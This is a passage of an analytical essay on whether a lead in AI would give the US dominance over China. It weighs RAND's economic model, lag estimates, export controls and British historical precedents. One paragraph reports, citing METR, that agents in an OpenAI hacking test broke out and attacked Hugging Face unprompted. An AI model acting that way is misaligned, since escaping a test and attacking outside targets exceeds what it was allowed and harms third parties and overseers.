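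Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But in May Anthropic had put the American lead at several months, so a slowdown of a year or two would probably outlast it unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and better protection against model theft. The short lead is presumably one reason. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for would be just about long enough for the slowdown he wants.

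### What governments have said

Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it were the leader. Russia has never been among the leading developers, so the remark makes more sense as a worry that another country would lead than as a plan for Russia to do so.

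American officials have promised victory without saying much about what it would mean. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission assumed that getting there first is worth a national crash programme, but did not say what the United States would do next. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 speaks of a race for "global dominance", but the prize it describes is more modest, a set of first-mover advantages that a rival could survive. It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

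In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with the remark and places it in a series of posts on Trump's own social network. Neither Kumari nor Leavy says what the winner would gain.

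Chinese leaders have also used the language of competition. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI was a strategic technology that would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. Abroad he has stressed access, telling the G20 summit in November 2024 that AI should not be a game for rich countries and the wealthy. After Amodei's essay of September 2026, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused him of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper was objecting to an American proposal to slow down. If Chinese officials share its view, they may see even restraint by the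 leading country as a way to keep its lead.

Apart from Putin's, these statements support a weaker claim than the four premises do, namely that AI matters greatly for national power and that it is better to be ahead. None of them says that AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent.

### From AI to power

A state needs some way to turn a lead in AI into power. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 on behalf of the research organisation RAND, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. The five problems are that AGI might produce sudden "wonder weapons", shift power between countries more gradually, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an agent in its own right, and make the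 world less stable during its development. Only wonder weapons and a gradual shift of power could give the leader an advantage over other states. Amateur weapon-makers and AI systems that act for themselves would also threaten the leader, perhaps before anyone else, because it has the most advanced systems.

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists possible wonder weapons, including devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, new generations of drones, sensors that make submarines visible, and a "fog of war machine" that produces elaborate deceptions. No state has publicly shown a weapon of this kind that AI invented, but armed forces do use AI in familiar types of weapons. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to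 coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a state could field a new capability of this sort within weeks. That timeline is plausible for software that runs on drones the army already owns, but much less plausible if the drones still have to be built.

Of the ways a lead in AI could lead to dominance, cyber operations have the best evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself and chain them into an attack. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese security analyst compared his country to a side still sharpening its swords while the other had set up an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic also says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it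 to get further into critical American infrastructure.

That point is fair, but the Firefox figure counts repairs. The same model helps whoever first uses it on a piece of software, whether to attack or repair it, so a lead is most valuable before defenders have access. No government has yet disarmed another with a cyberattack. Doing so would require reaching military networks that are often separate from the internet, disabling many at once, and keeping them disabled long enough to exploit the damage.

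In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, agents built by OpenAI broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR, in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei stressed that nobody had asked them to attack these targets. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right about the capability, this supports premise 2. But a swarm that picks its own targets is a poor tool for a government, which could not be sure where the swarm would stop once released against a rival.

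The larger claims depend on faster science. The most measurable progress is in programming and mathematics. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, and he claimed similar gains in biology and physics. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged that May. In September OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto takes this as the best evidence that two American companies are well ahead of everyone else.

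A computer can check code and proofs quickly and cheaply, but it can't do the same for most military research. A new alloy or engine has to be tested in the physical world, which takes time however clever the designer is. Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow things down. He thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would get around enough of them, but nobody can test this yet.

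The economic channel is just as speculative. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that automated labour could raise growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf the others. No large economy was growing at anything like that rate in 2026. The arithmetic also depends on what the follower does. Suppose that Arvenia and Belmark, the two invented countries, start with economies of equal size. Arvenia's grows by 30 per cent a year thanks to AI, while Belmark's grows by 3 per cent. After ten years Arvenia's economy is about ten times as large. But if Belmark automates two years after Arvenia and then grows just as fast, the ratio stops at

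$$\left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^{2} \approx 1.6.$$

This is close to the ratio between the American and Chinese economies in 2025 at market exchange rates, and that lead does not let the United States dictate to China. Growth would bring dominance only if the follower failed to automate for many years. The economic channel therefore requires either a strong form of premise 1 or a leader willing to hold the follower back, as in premise 3.

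AI might also bring influence without a fight. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a country's economic power could come to depend on how many advanced chips it has, since more chips would let it run more AI workers. Other countries might then depend on the leader for their chips, models and technical standards. Some of this dependence already exists, because American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to Kahl (2026), in *The Myth of the AI Race*. In January 2026 Amodei went further and raised the possibility that surveillance and propaganda by AI could be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. There is no example of such a takeover. In ordinary commerce, customers who feel too dependent on one supplier look for a second, and China offers one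 that is cheaper and nearly as good.

### Whether there is one race to win

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues that the AI competition has split into several domains and is not a single race with one winner. These domains include advanced models, computing infrastructure, the global spread of technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. The United States is ahead in models and far ahead in compute, while China may do better at selling cheap AI abroad and putting it into machines. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

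Kahl thought this had become even more likely after December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. He judged that the difference between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal for many everyday tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

Bauschard raises a similar objection against Amodei by asking, "Lead in what?" A country whose models rank higher on a leaderboard still has to find the minerals, make the motors, build the factories and train the units before it has a drone force. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is in a specific capability that one side can use and the other cannot counter. This is the distinction between a lead in capability and a lead in usable power. For drones, it favours China, which makes most of the world's small drones and their parts. To turn better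 models into a very large drone force, the United States would need either components that it now buys mostly from China or several years to replace them.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the winner-takes-all thinking that it says has taken hold of Washington and most of its think tanks. Defenders of the four premises can answer that their argument doesn't need a finish line. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" on four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It calls model capability the most important. But it concedes that China might make up for having slightly weaker AI by adopting it faster, which comes close to conceding Kahl's main point.

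A better answer is that Kahl's domains may not stay separate. If AI becomes good enough at research, a lead in models would also improve the leader's robots, chips and factories, and the split would be temporary. Anthropic makes a similar prediction, that frontier AI will accelerate work on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. Defenders of the dominance argument can add that Kahl measures the gap on the wrong tasks, because the argument concerns only the hardest ones. Two models may summarise a report equally well while only one can break into a well-defended network.

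Kahl and Aschenbrenner disagree largely because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Kahl is probably right about the systems he describes, whose effects depend on chips, factories and customers that no country has all of. Aschenbrenner is writing about systems that could create many of those things for themselves, and if they arrived, today's division of strengths would be little help in predicting who would come out ahead. Bauschard's reply is the hardest to answer. He asks why, if AI became powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances unimportant, anyone should assume that the government that built it would still be in control.

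## Whether a head start in AI grows or shrinks

A country four months behind in AI has systems half as capable as the leader's if capability doubles every four months, and a sixteenth as capable if it doubles every month. So a short head start could grow into a very large gap, as premise 1 requires, even if the follower stays only four months behind. The gap might not last, though, because the follower still reaches the leader's current capability four months later, and the gap shrinks if progress slows.

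### Countries that are late and countries that are shut out

Economic growth works in a similar way. In the earlier example, Arvenia grew at 30 per cent a year and Belmark at 3 per cent, which made Arvenia's economy about ten times as large as Belmark's after ten years. If Belmark joined the faster path after two years, Arvenia's economy would be only 1.6 times as large. Each further year of delay multiplies that ratio by 1.26, so a five-year delay would leave Arvenia about 3.2 times as rich. That is a large lead, but the ratio stops rising once Belmark joins the faster path.

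This reasoning assumes that growth settles at a constant rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative and tentative, examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing, without attacking anyone, if the growth rate kept rising. Forethought concludes that if the rate rose for long enough, the leader could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

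A simple curve shows how much growth this would take. Suppose that Arvenia's output is proportional to $1/(T-t)$, so that it grows ever faster as the date $t$ approaches $T$. (No real economy could follow this curve all the way, since it ends at infinity.) If Belmark follows the same curve $L$ years late, Arvenia's economy is larger by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{L}{T-t}.$$

With a delay of two years, Arvenia's output is 1.2 times the other country's ten years before $T$, 2 times two years before, and 9 times three months before. Arvenia would produce 99 per cent of the two countries' output only within about a week of $T$, when its economy would be nearly 500 times as large as it was ten years before $T$. A follower that is merely late can therefore fall very far behind, but only if growth keeps accelerating while the economy expands enormously.

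### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

These calculations take the delay as given, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models what might make a follower catch up or fall further behind.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in four things: the quality of their technology ($x$), how widely they have deployed AI ($z$), the hardware they have to run it ($h$), and their other capital, such as buildings and machines ($\kappa$). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gap in income per person is

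$$\Delta y = 0.3\,\Delta\kappa + 0.7\,(\Delta x + \Delta z),$$

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of income. AI counts as labour here, because Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace a human worker at any task.

The gaps then change over time. A dot means the rate of change per year.

$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta\,\Delta\bar{z}$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau(\Delta z - \Delta h)^+$$

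$$\Delta\dot{h} = \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

The three $\lambda$ terms measure how each gap affects its own growth. For most technologies, $\lambda_x$ is negative because followers copy the leader, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap about every five years. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI helps the leader build better AI, and the gap grows faster as it widens. Sytsma treats every positive value as an intelligence explosion.

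The other terms link the gaps. Countries learn from the AI they use ($\beta$), better AI spreads further through the economy ($\rho$), and higher income pays for more hardware ($\mu$). The symbol $\Delta\bar{z}$ stands for the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, since countries can't learn from AI they lack the chips to run. The $\tau$ term is a brake that acts only when the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap. These links form a loop in which better technology brings wider use and more income, the income buys chips, and wider use improves the technology again.

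At the start of each simulation the leader also gets an outside push in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The question is what happens to the gaps afterwards. If hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, they die out when

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho.$$

For a lead to shrink, the gaps must on balance tend to close by themselves, and that tendency must be stronger than the feedback loop between learning and use. The second condition can fail even when followers copy quickly, so a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion.

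A shortage of chips can hold the leader back too, as one of Sytsma's scenarios shows. It sets $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ at −0.15, $\beta$ at 0.2 and $\rho$ at 0.4. With plentiful hardware the gap would grow, because $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is 0.0225, which is less than $\beta\rho$ at 0.08. When hardware is scarce, the main condition for closing the gap becomes $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu) > \beta\mu$. The scenario sets $\lambda_h$ at −0.15 and $\mu$ at 0.05, so the left side is 0.015, the right side is 0.010, and the gap closes.

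Combining two speeds of capital adjustment with plentiful or scarce hardware gives four cases.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | The lead grows if better AI builds better AI, or if the loop between learning and use outruns copying | The lead grows if income buys hardware fast enough to outrun copying |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but the income gap takes longer to open | The lead grows if technology, hardware and capital reinforce one another after a delay |

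None of these conditions involves the size or length of the head start. In this model, a three-month lead and a two-year lead produce the same outcome, though the longer lead reaches it sooner.

### What the simulations can support

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, simulating twenty years each time. In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader ended up at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. In about a fifth, the forces closing the gap were stronger than those widening it. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

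These shares depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion from the start. The ranges also favour growing gaps in the other runs. Both $\beta$ and $\rho$ range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of two negative $\lambda$ values can't exceed 0.108. Sytsma says that no historical evidence exists for $\beta$ and $\rho$.

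Of the roughly 2,500 runs with an intelligence explosion, 1,942 (about 78 per cent) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 without one, 82 did, or 5 to 6 per cent. In 80 of those 82, the leader's income paid for ever more hardware. In the other two, the loop between learning and use produced the gap alone. So RAND's claim that a lead can become decisive without an intelligence explosion is correct, but this rarely happened within twenty years.

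The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly derived. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Eth and Davidson that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives a rate at which the gap would grow. But the model multiplies that rate, $\lambda_x$, by the existing gap, so the gap grows at the derived rate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the leader's gain below that ratio and exaggerates it above, including in the runs with very large gaps that produce the hundredfold results.

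Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One option, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its construction of infrastructure. Another, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and rules on government purchases to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
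|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share that weak denial prevented | 3% | 30% |
| Share that medium denial prevented | 6% | 68% |
| Share that strong denial prevented | 12% | 93% |
| Share that strong containment prevented | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helped. With an explosion under way, strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower began well before the gap reached fivefold. But even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, and $\lambda_x$ can be as high as 0.50. The finding that explosions resist intervention therefore depends heavily on how small the interventions were. It is also unclear how a follower would deny chips to the country that designs them, though China could perhaps use its control of rare-earth exports. In reality the leader is restricting chips, and these intervention runs do not cover that case.

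The model leaves out alliances, most trade, and the possibility that either side loses control of its AI. It includes only one product, and its parameters stay fixed during a run. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever. A lead in deployment would also raise the leader's income less if human workers remained important.

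### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the American lead over China agree fairly well. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from around the end of that year, reports that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

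The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap for longer, using an index that combines many tests into one score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The latest estimates are close to the average. The lag neither disappeared nor clearly grew over this period, even though American AI improved greatly.

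Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. These two figures are slightly inconsistent, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

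In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains why such figures can differ. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between the scores of two American ones. Counting from the weaker American model overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves fitted to each country's results. A sudden jump by the leader also widens the gap in points at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

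Reports that China has nearly caught up mostly compare test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure comes from LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

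A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* showed a very different gap on another index. The best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Newer models and a recent change in how the index works account for some of the difference. In any case, a percentage difference in test scores is a poor measure of how far one model is behind another, because both can answer most of the questions correctly and still be half a year apart. Only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese.

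### Chips, copying and the length of the lag

The American lead in compute is much larger, but estimates of its size vary widely. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Freedom Frequency puts American capacity at seven times China's, and 80,000 Hours puts it at sixteen times. This range suggests that chips are hard to count, perhaps because Chinese companies smuggle some and rent others abroad. Anthropic compares production, and expects Huawei to make 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

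A lead in months ought to follow from this. Suppose better software doubles what a given set of chips can do every six months, the pace of recent progress that Sytsma uses. If China has a seventh of the chips and equally good software, it reaches today's American level after

$$6 \times \log_2 7 \approx 17 \text{ months},$$

and if it has a sixteenth, after 24 months. If China's stock of chips also doubles every year, the answers fall to about 11 and 16 months. This is rough, and it assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best models. Still, the actual lag of six to nine months is shorter than any of these figures. Chinese companies are presumably making up the difference by using their chips more efficiently or concentrating them on fewer models, and by getting help from abroad.

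China doesn't seem to be making up for its shortage of chips with other advantages. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, considers three that people often mention. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power can't replace missing chips. It has many talented researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Its surveillance system collects a great deal of data, but progress increasingly depends on specialised training data, much of which Chinese laboratories still buy.

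Ordinary imitation does more to help rivals catch up. Researchers publish papers, and a successful product shows competitors that a method works. Distillation is a more direct form of imitation, in which a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than working out how to produce such answers independently. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it, according to Tom's Hardware.

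Distillation can shorten a lag but can't remove it, because somebody else has to build the original model first. It also stops working if the leader keeps its best model private. Companies have already made distillation harder by hiding the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

Spies could do more damage, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once and needs only chips to run it. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* at the forum LessWrong expects leaks and spying to decline steeply once AI systems replace human researchers, since no humans would then know the important secrets. That is plausible for methods that people carry in their heads, but weights are files, which a thief can steal without recruiting anyone. The commenter argues that a country deep in an intelligence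 explosion would also become much harder to hack, but nobody can check that yet.

US export controls aim to maintain the hardware gap by restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic describes ways around these controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which was legal because the law covered chip sales, not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

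By November the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, had allegedly delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips. The article suggests that the lag of open-weight models could grow to nine months, from three to six, if distillation also became harder. This is early evidence, but it fits the view that help from abroad has kept the lag short.

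### Whether AI has started to drive its own progress

In RAND's model and in Aschenbrenner's argument, AI that improves AI would make the American lead grow without limit. This loop sustains itself if each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without more people or chips.

Laboratories' figures, such as the 80 per cent of merged code that Anthropic credits to AI, measure AI's share of the coding rather than how much faster research goes. Suppose that writing code used to take 30 per cent of the staff's working time, and that AI now does four fifths of it without taking any staff time. Staff would save 24 per cent of their time, and their work would go about 1.3 times as fast. People would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. A much greater speed-up requires AI to take over those tasks too.

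In an experiment at OpenAI, three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand, but they still had to run the project. Their main job became designing the environment in which the AI agents worked and building ways to monitor them. For a time they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, recounts in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

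The trend in results doesn't show a self-sustaining loop either. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores on its capabilities index have risen in a straight line since September 2024, more than twice as fast as the scores of models that don't use step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning therefore sped up progress. If each advance were also speeding up the next, the line should curve upwards, and so far it hasn't. A point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability, though, so a straight line could hide some acceleration. Amodei dates the recent speed-up to about the summer of 2026, which may be too late to affect a two-year trend.

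Even a clear acceleration would confirm premise 1 only if the leader gained more from it than the follower. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own AI research. As long as American companies sell their best models, some of the benefit of automated research goes to their competitors. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal research, but it would give up revenue that pays for chips.

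### Anthropic's scenarios and Ding's reply

In its May 2026 essay, Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip restrictions and curbed the distillation of American models. Those models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the other, the loopholes remain, China is only a few months behind, and it gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

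A lead of 12 months would be large but not unprecedented, since Epoch AI has measured a gap of up to 14 months. A lead of 24 months would be far longer than any on record, but it isn't absurd, because the calculation from chips put China 11 to 24 months behind if it had no outside help. But that calculation assumed that the follower had equally good software, so its result did not depend on AI building AI.

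It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

About two weeks after Anthropic's essay, Ding disputed seven of its assumptions in ChinAI, beginning with the date it gives for transformative AI. Amodei's earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028, and Ding joked that transformative AI is always two years away. The forecast slipped by a year or so in sixteen months, which is a reason to doubt the new date but doesn't refute it.

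Ding's more important objection is that he expects new military capabilities to take years or decades to reach the field, not the weeks that Anthropic claims. His research is on how earlier technologies spread. He also denies that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, and points out that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share.

If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a follower has time to catch up before the leader can exploit its models. But if new technology spreads more slowly in China than in the United States, the American lead in usable power could become larger than its lead in models. Ding's evidence counts against Anthropic's second scenario more than against a long American lead.

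Ding and Anthropic also disagree about the drawbacks of export controls. Ding warns that controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which later American restrictions could not reach. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that its chipmakers are still far behind. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has since begun moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, the kind of change Ding feared. Whether this matters depends on how soon AI affects national power. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Chinese chips that become competitive in 2035 will be too late. If AI takes more than a decade to affect national power, the controls may give up a long-term advantage for a temporary one.

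One reader of ChinAI objected, fairly, that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will improve itself quickly. Ding answers that possibility by citing the difficulties of OpenAI's three engineers, but those difficulties came from the tools they had at the time. If AI took over research completely, the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast the gap between the best models grew, though armies would still need time to put the leader's inventions to use.

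## Industrial and naval leads before 1914

Under premise 2, a large AI lead would convert into power. Nobody has yet seen this happen, but the outcomes of three older leads, all British, are known. Britain had better ships and guns than China in the First Opium War, more modern industry than any other country for most of the nineteenth century, and, in 1906, a battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, that outclassed every other afloat.

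### The First Opium War, 1839 to 1842

In 1839 officials of China's Qing dynasty confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had brought to Canton. Britain sent an expedition to demand compensation and better terms of trade. Over the whole war it used about 19,000 soldiers, sailors and marines, more than a third of them from the Indian army. The Qing had some 222,000 soldiers in the coastal provinces, though most stayed in scattered garrisons and never met the British. About 3,100 Chinese and 87 British soldiers and sailors died in the fighting, a ratio of 36 to 1. (Disease was far more dangerous to the British, and killed more than 400 of them on a single island in 1840.)

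The most famous British weapon was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company. It carried only two large guns, but it could move against wind and current and needed just six feet of water, so it could enter rivers that ordinary warships could not. In March 1841 the *Nemesis* and five other vessels spent three days in a channel near Canton that the Chinese had thought foreign ships could not use. They took six forts and destroyed nine junks, and three of their men were wounded.

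But Britain won its first battles without the *Nemesis*. Sailing warships took the island of Chusan in July 1840 after a bombardment of a few minutes, and the steamer didn't reach China until late that year. Steam mattered most at the end of the war. In the summer of 1842, steamers towed the big sailing ships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. The canal carried grain to Beijing, so the British could cut off much of the capital's food. They went on to Nanjing, and the Qing negotiators gave in.

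The treaty of August 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong Island, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports. It also ended the monopoly of a few licensed merchants over foreign trade at Canton. The terms were harsh, but Britain did not take over the Chinese government, and the Qing dynasty lasted until 1912. China legalized opium imports only after a second war, which ended in 1860.

Technology was not the only reason Britain defeated China in the First Opium War. The Qing state collected a much smaller share of national income in tax than Britain did, and it had let its forts, guns and training decay. Its reinforcements marched for weeks to cover distances that British ships covered in days. Its commanders also lied to the emperor. In May 1841 about 6,000 British troops defeated 45,000 Chinese at Canton and made the city pay a ransom, but the Chinese commander reported that the British had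 begged for permission to trade. Such reports kept the government from correcting its mistakes, a problem that better weapons would not have solved.

Better organisation could have won the Qing a battle, but probably not a war against enemies who could choose where to land and could always return. In June 1859, during the Second Opium War, well-prepared Qing gunners at the Taku forts, on the river route to Beijing, drove off a British and French attack and killed or wounded more than 400 men, even though the attackers had steam gunboats and better technology than in 1842. The attackers came back the next year with a much larger force, took the forts and occupied Beijing.

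Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. China's attempts to catch up fit this argument well. As early as June 1842 the British met new Chinese paddle boats with men inside turning the wheels instead of engines. By 1885 China had bought two German-built ironclads that were more powerful than any ship in the Japanese navy. But regional officials ran China's fleets separately, and most of the southern ships stayed away when war with Japan began in 1894. By February 1895 Japan had destroyed or captured the northern fleet, including both ironclads.

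Britain's lead over China lasted more than fifty years, largely because China found it much harder to reorganise its navy than to buy ships. Britain kept its gains even longer, giving up its legal privileges in China in 1943, when the two countries were allies against Japan, and returning Hong Kong in 1997.

### Britain's industrial lead and its end

Britain did not win the Opium War by manufacturing more than China. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, counting both handwork and factory work. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages.

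| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's total manufacturing output did not match China's until about 1860, so China was still the larger manufacturer when it lost to the steamer *Nemesis*. But the cloth that millions of households made by hand did little to help China fight a steamer. Output per head is a better guide to how modern an industry is, and in 1830 Britain's was about four times China's, according to Bairoch's figures in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*.

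In 1880, at its peak, Britain did nearly a quarter of the world's manufacturing with about 2.5 per cent of the world's people. This paid for the largest navy, and British banks lent money on every continent. This wealth and naval power did not give Britain control over the other great powers. In 1864 Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark, which had hoped for British help. The British government disapproved but did not intervene, because it had no army that could fight Prussia's. Within seven years Prussia had united Germany, which became Britain's main rival.

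Britain also tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither law worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in Derbyshire, left for the United States in 1789 and built a mill in Rhode Island from memory.

The United States became the largest manufacturer between 1880 and 1900, and Germany also passed Britain before the First World War. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, which uses a different set of estimates, gives the United States 35.8 per cent of world manufacturing in 1913, Germany 15.7 and Britain 14.0. It puts Britain at 31.8 per cent in 1870, well above Bairoch's figure for 1880, probably because it leaves out much of the work done by hand. Britain's peak share was therefore between a quarter and a third, depending on what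 is counted.

No one defeated Britain to end this lead, and British industry never stopped growing. Its output per head rose from 64 in 1860 to 115 in 1913, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. The United States had reached 126 by then, but Germany only 85. Germany made more in total because it had about 67 million people to Britain's 46 million:

$$\frac{85 \times 67}{115 \times 46} \approx 1.08.$$

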